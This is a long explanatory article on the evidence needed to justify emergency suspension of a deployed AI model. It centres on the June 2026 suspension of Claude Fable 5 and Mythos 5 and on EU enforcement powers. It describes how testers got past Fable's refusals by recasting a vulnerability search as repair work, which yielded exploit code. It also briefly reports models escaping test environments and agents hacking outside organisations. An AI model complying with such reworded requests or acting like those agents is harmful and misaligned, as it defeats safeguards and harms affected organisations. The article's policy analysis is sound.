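# What Evidence Should Justify Emergency Suspension of a Deployed AI Model

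## What an emergency suspension is and what must be decided

An emergency suspension takes an AI model out of use, wholly or partly, before anyone has finished investigating whether the model is dangerous. A government agency may order a suspension, or the company that runs the model may impose one on its own. Whoever suspends the model expects to confirm, narrow or lift the suspension after learning more. The main example so far is from June 12, 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone.

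The difficulty is mostly timing. Harm may occur while officials wait for full evidence, but suspending the model on the first alarming report may take a useful and harmless tool away from many people.

### Suspension, restriction, withdrawal and recall

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, defines two of these four words. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the Act's list of definitions, defines a recall as any measure that aims to return an AI system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use after it has reached deployers, the organisations and professionals who use it. A withdrawal is any measure that aims to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 but left both definitions unchanged, as the amended *Article 3* shows.

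The list has no entry for "suspension" or "restriction". A restriction blocks one function, one region or one group of users, so it is narrower than a full suspension. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), an early framework for responding to incidents with advanced models, recommends that developers build the capacity to quickly restrict some or all of a model's functions, or access for some or all users, with emergency shutdown as the most extreme option. In one of its scenarios, the developer caps the number of prompts per hour, spends several months finding the people responsible and tightening controls on them, and then lifts the cap.

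The four words overlap, so one order can be both a suspension and a recall. Recall and withdrawal describe how far a measure reaches, while suspension describes its timing, as an order that comes before the investigation ends and can be lifted. The EU definitions fit AI models a little awkwardly. They cover AI "systems", meaning finished products, whereas an emergency order may target the general-purpose model underneath many products. They also don't count a person who uses a chatbot at home for private purposes as a deployer.

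Ordinary usage is even looser. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, a comment by the lawyer Loveless on the June 2026 order, calls the same event both a "suspension" and a "recall", and the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the government as having in effect withdrawn the technology. Strictly speaking, the Commerce Department demanded a restriction, since its letter concerned one group of users, and Anthropic's response made it a full suspension. The difference matters because evidence strong enough to justify a restriction may be too weak to justify a full suspension.

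### Hosted models, open weights, safeguards and jailbreaks

A model's weights are the numbers it learns during training. The weights and the architecture, which specifies how those numbers combine, make up the entire working model. A hosted model's weights stay on servers that the provider controls. The user sends a prompt over the internet, and the servers run it through the weights and return an answer. The user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code, as the Harvard Law Review essay points out.

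Customers can use a hosted model only while the provider keeps answering their requests. The provider can refuse an account, a country or a type of request, or it can shut the model off entirely. Because customers hold no copy, a shutdown ends new supply and existing use together, which makes withdrawal and recall nearly the same. It also stops the products that other companies have built on the model, whether or not those products had anything to do with the danger.

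An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The developer can withdraw it by taking the file down, but copies already on other people's machines keep running. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on how to release such models, describes them as having "no undo button". Open-weight models also limit what suspending a hosted model can achieve, because they are not far behind closed ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the best open-weight models about one year behind the best closed models, while *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the gap at only several months. If that gap holds, suspending a hosted model may delay the spread of a dangerous ability by months but is unlikely to prevent it for good.

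Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that developers use to stop a model from giving dangerous help. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, lists the usual kinds when addressing nonconsensual sexual images: refusal training, guardrails on prompts, content classification and filtering, and abuse detection. Refusal training changes the model's weights so that it tends to decline. A classifier is a separate program, often a smaller model, that labels a prompt or draft answer as acceptable or not so that the provider's system can block it. Abuse detection looks for suspicious patterns across many requests. Developers combine these safeguards, hoping that one will catch what another misses.

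The provider of a hosted model can tighten a classifier without retraining anything. Someone running a downloaded copy can leave out the classifier and train away the refusals. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an update on technical safeguards, found numerous open-weight models that people had retrained to do harmful tasks or to drop their safeguards. But retraining does not always produce a dangerous model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI retrained its open-weight gpt-oss models for harmful purposes as a test and publicly reported that the results did not reach its thresholds for high capability.

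A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block. A narrow jailbreak unlocks a single behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of forbidden requests. A report that states only that somebody has jailbroken the model is therefore very incomplete. It omits how much the technique unlocks and the added capability, meaning what the model then lets a person do beyond what other available tools already allow. Anthropic's apparent answer to the June 2026 order, as Loveless summarises it, relied on both points.

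### Standards of proof, and the burden of proof

A standard of proof sets how strong the evidence must be before a decision-maker may act. The Congressional Research Service's *Standards of Proof in Federal Criminal Law* (2026), written for the US Congress, ranks the American standards, the lowest being a hunch, which justifies no action. In one of its examples, an officer stopped two airport travellers because they carried similar bags, stood apart in a line and kept glancing at each other. The officer found cocaine, but the Supreme Court held that the grounds for the stop were insufficient, because the test was what the officer knew beforehand. Anyone reviewing a suspension months later will also be tempted to judge it by what was found afterwards.

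Reasonable suspicion is the lowest standard that permits action. It requires specific facts that the official can state and the inferences they reasonably support. A police officer with such facts may pat down someone's outer clothing for a weapon. An arrest requires the higher standard of probable cause, a "fair probability" of a crime, which can still be less than 50 percent. Lighter intrusions generally need less proof, and by the same principle, restricting a model should require less evidence than shutting it off.

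A prima facie case is one strong enough to succeed if the other side offers no answer. For example, a lender makes a prima facie case by producing a signed loan agreement and a record of missed payments, but the case fails if the borrower produces receipts. The idea is related to what lawyers call the burden of production. Nance's *The Burdens of Proof* explains that, for this burden, the court asks whether the evidence is good enough to warrant a decision by the factfinder. A prima facie case is a slightly odd fit on the ladder because it is judged on one side's evidence before the other side has replied. Officials who suspend a model without a hearing often have to decide at that same stage.

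"More likely than not" (lawyers say "preponderance of the evidence") means a probability above 50 percent. It is the default standard in American civil cases. In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a food distributor that had paid its sales representatives no overtime had to meet this standard to show that they were exempt as outside salesmen.

Clear and convincing evidence is a higher standard, exceeded only by proof beyond a reasonable doubt, the standard for criminal convictions. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *1.7 Burden of Proof*, requires a "firm belief or conviction" that the claim is highly probable. The US government must meet this standard to take away a person's citizenship.

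Judges interpret these phrases differently. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reports a survey that asked 124 judges, nearly all from state trial courts, to express them as percentages. On average they put reasonable suspicion at 42 percent, probable cause at 50, more likely than not at 54, clear and convincing evidence at 73 and beyond a reasonable doubt at 90. They disagreed most about the lower standards. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread around the average, was 22.5 points for reasonable suspicion and 5.4 for more likely than not. The survey used a convenience sample, but the disagreement matters in emergencies because officials are likely to be working with the lower standards, and two careful people can mean quite different things by "reasonable suspicion".

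In the U.S. Supreme Court case *In re Winship* (1970), Justice Harlan gave the classic explanation for having different standards of proof. A New York judge had found that a 12-year-old boy stole $112 from a pocketbook, while acknowledging that the proof might not establish this beyond a reasonable doubt. The boy faced up to six years in a training school. The Court reversed. In a separate opinion, Harlan reasoned that a factfinder can only form a belief about what probably happened, and will sometimes be wrong. A higher standard makes one kind of mistake rarer and the opposite kind more common, so the choice of standard should reflect how bad each mistake is.

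The burden of proof is a separate matter that determines which side loses if the evidence leaves the question open. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005) is an unusually clear example. The parents of a disabled boy challenged the school plan their district had offered him. The hearing judge thought the evidence was close, placed the burden on the parents, and ruled for the district. After a higher court moved the burden to the district, the same judge found the evidence evenly balanced and ruled for the parents.

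The Supreme Court put the burden back on the parents, following the usual rule that the party who wants a change must justify it. Under that rule, whoever wants to suspend a deployed model would bear the burden. The Court said the parents' most plausible argument for an exception was that nobody should have to prove facts that only the opponent knows. But it noted that this principle has many qualifications and that the law already gave parents access to the school's records. An AI provider likewise holds the usage logs, the weights and the internal test results, and a duty to hand over its records could address this imbalance without shifting the burden.

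### How an emergency differs from an ordinary case

In an ordinary enforcement case, the authority investigates, hears the company and then decides, often after the harm has happened. The AI Act, for example, defines a "serious incident" as one that has led to a death, damage to property or another listed result. In an emergency, the authority may suspend a model before any such harm occurs and with little evidence.

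Courts have long dealt with a similar situation through the preliminary injunction, an order that keeps matters as they are until trial. In *University of Texas v. Camenisch* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that judges grant these orders in haste, with less formal procedures and less complete evidence than a trial would require. The findings therefore do not bind the court at trial, and a finding that one side is likely to win does not decide the case. Similarly, a provisional finding that a model is dangerous should not become final merely because nobody has reviewed it.

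The same case shows that reversing an order may not undo its effects. A court had ordered the university to pay for a deaf student's sign-language interpreter while the lawsuit ran. By the time the appeal court ruled, the university had paid and the student had graduated, so the only question left was who should bear the cost. Similarly, a provider can restore access to a suspended model in a moment but cannot give users back the weeks they lost.

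Suspensions also differ from trials in what the evidence has to prove. A trial mostly has to determine whether a past event took place, whereas a suspension depends on a forecast. An engineer may be able to show within an hour that a jailbreak works, but no amount of testing can establish with the same certainty whether anyone will use it to disable a hospital. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so even a small chance of severe harm can be a serious risk. An official who demands "clear and convincing evidence of danger" has to specify whether the evidence must clearly show that the harm will happen or only that there is a real chance of it, which is much easier to show.

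### The two ways of being wrong

A decision to suspend or not, taken while the truth is still unknown, has four possible outcomes.

| | Suspend the model | Leave it in use |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is serious enough to justify suspension | Justified suspension | Missed danger |
| The danger is absent or too slight | Mistaken suspension, or false alarm | Justified restraint |

A decision-maker can miss a real danger or suspend a model by mistake. With the same evidence, they can make one error rarer only by making the other more common, but better evidence can reduce both. The suspension threshold is the lowest probability of real danger at which suspending is better than not suspending. Where to set it depends on how much harm each error does.

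Neither error is easy to see afterwards. If a suspended model causes no harm, the suspension may have worked or there may have been no harm to prevent. A missed danger comes to light only if the harm occurs and somebody traces it to the model. In its discussion of open-weight models, *Beyond the Binary* warns against treating the absence of catastrophic misuse so far as evidence of safety. That goes slightly too far, because long and heavy use without harm is some evidence of safety, though weak evidence when the feared event is rare. A suspension can also be a mistake by the table's definition and still have been reasonable given what people knew at the time.

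Anyone who has to order, contest or judge a suspension needs answers to these questions, roughly in this order:

1. Who has the legal or practical power to suspend the model, and what must they show?
2. Are the first reports credible, and do they reveal any added capability?
3. If the harm came, could money or later correction make it good?
4. How much evidence do regulators of consumer products and medicines need before they act early?
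5. What would a mistaken suspension cost, and who would pay?
6. Which measure would reduce the danger with the least disruption, and can it still reach the copies already in use?
7. Given the cost of each error, how probable must the danger be?
8. When does the provider get a hearing, who reviews the order, and what would be enough to lift it?

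## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They were the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity, through Project Glasswing. Anthropic had said repeatedly that models of this class were too good at hacking for general release. Anyone who completely bypassed Fable 5's safeguards would therefore have hacking capabilities that Anthropic thought the public should not have.

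### From the release to the shutdown

The government and Anthropic were already on bad terms. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a contract dispute in which Anthropic wanted to bar the Pentagon from using its models to control autonomous weapons or for mass domestic surveillance. The administration labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic challenged the label in court. The two sides also disagreed over access to an earlier Mythos model. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House claims that it first threatened export controls at that point, but a source close to Anthropic said the company had revoked the access without any such threat.

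The warning about Fable came from Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Amazon researchers testing the new model found a way to get cybersecurity help that its safeguards should have blocked, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan attribute this account to two people familiar with Amazon. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that another unnamed source told Politico the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Publicly, Amazon said only that governments often seek its counsel on security risks.

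At least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, unnamed officials said that five companies besides Amazon had found a workaround. Anthropic believed on Friday that the government had seen one potential jailbreak. Neither outlet names the other companies, and it is unclear whether they were repeating Amazon's finding or reporting their own.

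The two sides disagree about whether officials tried persuasion on Friday, June 12, before they set a deadline and issued the written order. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at the company described a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time in which the government demanded that Anthropic take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", which it did not explain. There were several calls that day, so parts of both accounts may be true.

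The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), nearly three hours after the reported deadline. In the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. He cited export control law and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Bloomberg (2026), which saw a copy, reported that he gave no reason why the restrictions were necessary.

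"Any foreign national" included people living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut out all users. They lost access to Fable at about 10 p.m., less than four days after its release.

### What the government had

The Amazon report is the only piece of the government's evidence that anyone has publicly described in detail, and the descriptions come from Anthropic and one outside reader. Amazon did not confirm that it had tested the models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. The outside reader was Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, set up Microsoft's first programme to reward people who report bugs, and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce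 Department. Anthropic gave her the report and asked for her opinion. She told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* describes the tests. The researchers asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, a weaker Anthropic model, to review code for security problems. Some of it was open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws, and some was new code in which the researchers had planted flaws. Fable refused, but it complied when they reworded the request as ordinary repair work. They then turned its output into scripts that test whether the repairs work, using a manual process with several steps.

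Moussouris concluded that this was not a bypass. Defenders find, fix and test this way every day, and she thought a model that couldn't help them would be of little use for security. Her technical description is probably reliable, since Anthropic's later account agrees with it and the government has not publicly contradicted it. Her conclusion is more debatable. As *Fix this code* (Kahn, 2026) points out, a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same route to look for weak points. Fable's safeguards had also blocked the researchers' first request, so rewording it got them something Anthropic had meant to withhold.

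*Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable* (WIRED, 2026) reports that White House officials also asked the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and code-breaking, to help review the problem. The agency replied that it believed someone could remove Fable's guardrails, according to people briefed on the matter. Digital Today, a Korean outlet, likewise reported that officials had the NSA review Amazon's findings and judged the evidence sufficient. If so, this was the most important check anyone made before the order. But it took a day at most, and WIRED's account does not describe what the agency tested or whether it meant some of the guardrails or all of them. The NSA also may not have been a neutral reviewer. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that it was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

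The third element is a suspicion that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed person who said the White House acted partly because of this suspicion. Albergotti could not establish which group it was, how it got in or how the White House found out. Anthropic said officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls. Nolan, summarizing the story, wrote that the group used the jailbreak that Amazon discovered, but Albergotti did not report this.

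The suspicion may go back to the South Korean telecommunications company. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* makes that connection, drawing on the Washington Post, and cautions that the Post's owner, Jeff Bezos, is also Amazon's executive chairman. If so, the suspicion was weak support for the order, because it concerned a Glasswing customer that Anthropic had already cut off, and Fable's safeguards would not have affected what that customer could do. Evidence that an outsider had copied Mythos or was still using it would have been much more serious, but no such evidence has become public.

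### Whether Anthropic refused to act

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly his AI czar, made the government's case publicly on Saturday, June 13. He said a partner trusted by both sides had found a way through the guardrails separating Fable from the full hacking abilities of Mythos. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and "reluctantly" issued the controls when he refused. Sacks added that Anthropic could hardly call a bypass "not serious" after lobbying for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. His account was at least partly secondhand. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reproduces the opening of his post, in which he presents these claims as what he believes after talking to people inside and outside government.

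An unnamed official told Fox Business that Anthropic had been reckless and had claimed that Amodei was at a wellness retreat and out of reach. A source close to the company denied that there was any retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) quotes another unnamed official describing export controls as "a last resort after begging them for hours". A person close to Anthropic replied that there had been no begging or asking, only a deadline.

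Both sides agree that Amodei argued on the calls that the bypass was specific and less dangerous than a broad jailbreak, and that Anthropic kept the models running until it had the written order. So Anthropic did decline to withdraw them voluntarily that afternoon. It is much less clear whether it also refused to repair them. The source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything and had received no details of what to fix. The complaint about missing details has some force, but it is weakened by the fact that Amazon had already told Anthropic about the problem. The demand to fix or withdraw the models within 90 minutes was in practice a demand to withdraw them, because the eventual repair required training a new classifier and the models stayed off for more than two weeks.

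A company's refusal can justify compulsion once officials have good reason to think its model is dangerous. The refusal itself is little evidence of danger, except that a company that plays down a real flaw may take longer to fix it.

### Anthropic's reply

In a statement on the evening of June 12, Anthropic said that the bypass was narrow and consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. According to the company, the demonstration it had reviewed turned up only a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known, and other public models could find them without any bypass. It named OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as one model that could match the ability demonstrated. Anthropic also objected to the standard the government seemed to be applying. It argued that every safeguard in the industry is open to narrow jailbreaks,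 so treating one as grounds for a recall "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

The last argument depends on the standard, which nobody outside the government knew because the letter didn't state one. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models posed no comparable threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On that view, a narrow jailbreak matters only when the safeguards protect an exceptionally capable model, and most of the industry need not worry about suspension. Jassy, however, had told Bessent that the hacking abilities of all the leading labs' models worried him.

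About 100 security professionals, from companies including Nvidia, Google and Adobe, soon signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that the order had taken the best tools away from defenders. Most signatories hadn't read the Amazon report, but Moussouris, who also signed, had. One unnamed source told Axios, according to Kahn, that the administration viewed her as a "radical Democrat" and that involving her had made matters worse, but neither claim rebuts her technical description.

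The disagreement is about what the Amazon tests imply for harder tasks. The public descriptions of the report don't support officials' claim that the bypass unlocked Mythos's dangerous abilities, or Fox Business's report that it unlocked all of them. Mythos was alarming because it could find previously unknown flaws and combine several into a complete attack without human help. Kahn notes that the bypass, as Moussouris describes it, did not unlock this ability. However, the researchers had given Fable fairly easy material. A reworded request that works on easy code might also work on harder code, where Fable's extra ability would matter more. That possibility, which the tests don't rule out, is probably the best argument for having taken the report seriously.

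### What came out later

Talks at the Commerce Department on Monday, June 15, ended with the controls still in place. Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who leads its testing for dangerous capabilities, and security researcher Nicholas Carlini. Scientists from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing body, also attended. A person briefed on the talks told WIRED that the department was willing to bring Fable back, but probably only if Anthropic fully resolved the jailbreak concerns.

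Over the following two weeks, Anthropic worked through the report with the government and Amazon. Its June 30 account included two findings that were missing from its first statement. The first, which was unhelpful to the company, was that in one case Fable had written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw it had identified. The June 12 statement mentioned only that the technique had identified vulnerabilities.

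The second finding supported Anthropic's main argument. Its testers gave the same tasks to other models and found that many less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models they tried on the exploit demonstration could produce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but it named the models, and the claim is fairly easy to check. The tests are good evidence that what Amazon showed gave attackers little or nothing new. They covered only the flaws in the report, so they don't show what Fable would have done with harder code.

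Anthropic trained a new classifier anyway, which blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time. That figure covers only one known technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would block new ones. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this account is accurate, government testers thought highly of the old safeguards, whose weakness had prompted the order.

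Anthropic acknowledged that, since the repair, the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it did not publish how much more often. Moussouris had predicted in June that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. She was wrong that it couldn't be fixed, if blocking the reported technique counts as a fix, but apparently right that defenders would be affected. In July she complained in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that defensive work kept triggering the safeguards.

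When the classifier blocks a request to Fable, the request goes to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic had found able to reproduce Amazon's results. The repair may therefore have had less effect on what a user can get than on which model provides it. But it gave the government a concrete improvement to cite when it lifted the controls.

On June 26 Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return for a list of approved organisations, on the ground that appropriate safeguards were in place. His letter, as quoted in Reddie (2026), covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. This avoided the problem that had turned a restriction into a full shutdown, because a provider can check a customer's organisation much more easily than their nationality. Fable 5 returned a few days later. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the Pentagon and the NSA had still not approved it on June 27,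 although other agencies had.

On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. His statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, referred to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented". In export control, diversion means technology reaching people who should not have it. Anthropic restored access to Fable on July 1.

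In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary whose bureau administers export controls, told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). The NSA could still have given an opinion, but Kessler's account suggests that the agency's view reached decision-makers informally, through the White House, without a process in which other departments could have questioned it.

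### How firm the evidence was when the order went out

The main claims differ both in who supports them and in how much officials could have known at 5:21 p.m. on June 12.

| Claim | Who supports it | Position at the time of the order |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording a request got Fable 5 to find flaws it had refused to look for | Anthropic and Moussouris, both on the record after reading the report | Officials knew of Amazon's finding |
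| Fable 5 also wrote code exploiting one flaw | Anthropic, on the record | In the report, but Anthropic's public statement omitted it |
| Someone could strip away Fable 5's guardrails | The NSA, according to unnamed people | Officials reportedly had this opinion |
| A China-linked group had accessed Mythos | One unnamed person | A suspicion, on evidence that remains unknown |
| Anthropic refused to repair the model | Sacks, partly second-hand, and unnamed officials; unnamed company sources deny it | Known only to those on the calls |
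| Anthropic had 90 minutes to take the models down | Unnamed sources close to the company | Known only to those on the calls |
| Weaker models could do the same | Anthropic, on the record | Anthropic had asserted it; the results for named models came on June 30 |

Officials therefore had good evidence of a gap in one safeguard and an expert opinion that the gap might be much wider. Nothing in the public record suggests that they had compared Fable's results with those of other models. Anthropic told them on Friday that such a comparison would come out in its favour, but they were not persuaded. They had reason to be wary of an untested claim from the company with the most to lose. But the comparison would probably have been quick, since several other models were already on public sale. The Amazon report may have included part of it, because the researchers had put the same requests to Opus,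 though Moussouris does not record how well Opus did.

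## Who can suspend a model, and what each must show

The June order relied on export control law, which Congress did not write with hosted AI models in mind. A developer can switch off its own model at any time, and since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against makers of general-purpose models. Two bills from July 2026 would give American officials powers designed for AI. Nearly all of these texts describe the event or risk that permits a suspension, but few specify how strong the evidence must be.

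### Developers

A company that hosts its own model can suspend it within minutes on a suspicion, and can check its usage logs first. The main deterrents are lost income and angry customers.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI contains some of the main public commitments. Providers sign this voluntary document to show how they will meet their duties under the AI Act, and the European Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed it. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed to reassess risks after serious incidents, report cyber incidents and introduce new safeguards when risks are no longer acceptable. Only the last of these commitments clearly covers a warning like Amazon's, which described a successful test and no actual harm. Under that commitment, the company is the first to judge whether the risks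 are acceptable.

Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators could check whether companies keep these commitments. He also wanted regulators to specify what they might require, such as cutting a model's internet access until the provider has dealt with its safety problems. But he saw a weakness in relying on market restrictions, because a provider can say that it has fixed the problem or replaced the model.

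Only days before the June order, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in an essay that a government should have the power to block a frontier model found, "in light of third-party assessment, to present unacceptable risks" (quoted in Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. "Unacceptable" is as open to interpretation as the wording in the Code, but using an outside assessor is a real improvement on leaving the judgment to the developer.

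### The European Commission

*Article 88, EU AI Act* gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models, and the Commission assigns this work to its AI Office. A national authority that is worried about such a model can ask the Commission to act.

The Commission gathers evidence first. *Article 91* lets it request a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance, even if it doesn't suspect any danger. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the first use of the new powers in August 2026, when the Commission demanded information on security, safety and copyright. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) says the demand went to more than 30 providers, most of them not already in informal contact with the AI Office.

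If documents are not enough, *Article 92* lets the AI Office test the model to assess compliance or investigate a "systemic risk", roughly a large-scale risk that comes with the most capable models. An alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts is one reason to begin. The Commission's procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), also let the Commission request access to the model's weights and require the provider to switch off any logging that would record the Commission's tests. These powers largely solve the problem of a provider holding all the evidence, provided there is time to use them.

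*Article 93* gives the Commission the power to suspend a model. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request that the provider comply with certain basic duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A request to reduce a risk also requires an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". The article sets no further condition for restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. Oddly, on a literal reading, the Commission therefore needs more evidence to request a risk-reduction measure, such as a better filter, than to request a recall.

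Lawmakers probably did not intend that. EU law generally requires measures to be proportionate, and a court would struggle to see how a recall could be "necessary" on weaker evidence than a milder step requires. A provider contesting a recall should argue that the Commission needs at least a serious and substantiated concern. The Commission's best answer is that the text states this requirement for the milder step but not for a recall.

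Article 93 lets the European Commission "request" action from a provider, but a provider that refuses risks a fine. Cornelißen gives the maximum as 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Shortly before the powers took effect, the Commission described technical discussions with providers as its "first tool of choice" and said it would keep its formal powers for cases where those discussions are not sufficient. If a provider offers commitments during a formal dialogue under Article 93, the Commission may make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

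On September 11, 2026, after several incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary", according to an AFP report quoted by Cornelißen. Article 93 does not contain the phrase "extreme cases". The phrase may show providers how the Commission intends to use its power, but a spokesperson's answer at a press briefing does not bind the Commission.

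#### The emergency route

The procedural regulation, which took effect on August 10, 2026, gives the European Commission a faster power. Article 5(3) allows it to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings for a fine. The article requires both urgency "due to a risk of serious damage" to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers, and a "prima facie finding of an infringement".

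This is the closest thing in current EU law to a test for emergency suspension of a general-purpose model. The Commission must show prima facie that there is an infringement. It must also show "a risk of serious damage", but the regulation does not specify how probable the damage must be or how well the Commission must prove it.

So the Commission could not use Article 5(3) against a dangerous model if, on the available evidence, its provider had done everything the Act requires. This gap is smaller for the most advanced models, because their providers must assess and mitigate systemic risks, and a serious danger that a provider has left in place is some evidence, though not conclusive, that it failed to do so. If the Commission had received the Amazon report about Fable 5, it would have had to explain why one reworded request that got past a filter showed a breach of the Act, when developers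 do not know how to build a filter that nobody can get past.

A provider could also challenge the power itself. The regulation cites two provisions of the AI Act as its main legal basis, one on arrangements for evaluating models and one on procedures for fines, and its opening article describes its subject in the same terms. The provider could argue that procedural rules cannot create a new power to order a model off the market, particularly when Article 93 already covers restrictions and uses the softer word "request". The Commission could reply that urgent measures are an ordinary part of enforcement and that Article 93 shows lawmakers accepted restrictions as a remedy. The provider's argument seems reasonably strong, so an official who can wait a few days may be safer using Article 93.

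#### Models that are still in testing

Lawyers also disagree about how far the Commission's powers reach before release. The question arose because models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had escaped test environments and entered other organisations' systems. The Commission told Soares that providers' duties to manage systemic risk apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, replied that the Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as "placing on the market". A power to restrict a product's sale has little effect before the product is released.

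Both may be right, since a duty can apply before a particular remedy is available. The Commission could demand information about an unreleased model, and perhaps require mitigation, without having an obvious way to order a withdrawal. This difficulty doesn't arise for a model already on the EU market. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, so it may have to settle the point soon.

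Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, thinks that the legal powers are sufficient but that the AI Office lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise. These gaps affect what evidence officials have as well as how quickly they can act. Soares notes that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a report the Act required about one of its incidents, and officials cannot assess dangers they don't know about.

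### National authorities in the EU

National market surveillance authorities, which police product safety in each member state, deal with finished AI systems. *Article 79* sets out their procedure and gives August 2, 2026 as the date it begins to apply. The procedure is slower than the term "provisional measures" suggests.

"Sufficient reason to consider" that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights entitles an authority only to evaluate the system. If the authority then finds that the system breaks the Act's requirements, it must tell the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. The authority imposes its own provisional ban, restriction or recall only if the operator fails to take adequate action. In the original wording published by the European Commission, that measure counts as justified unless another country's authority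 or the Commission objects within three months.

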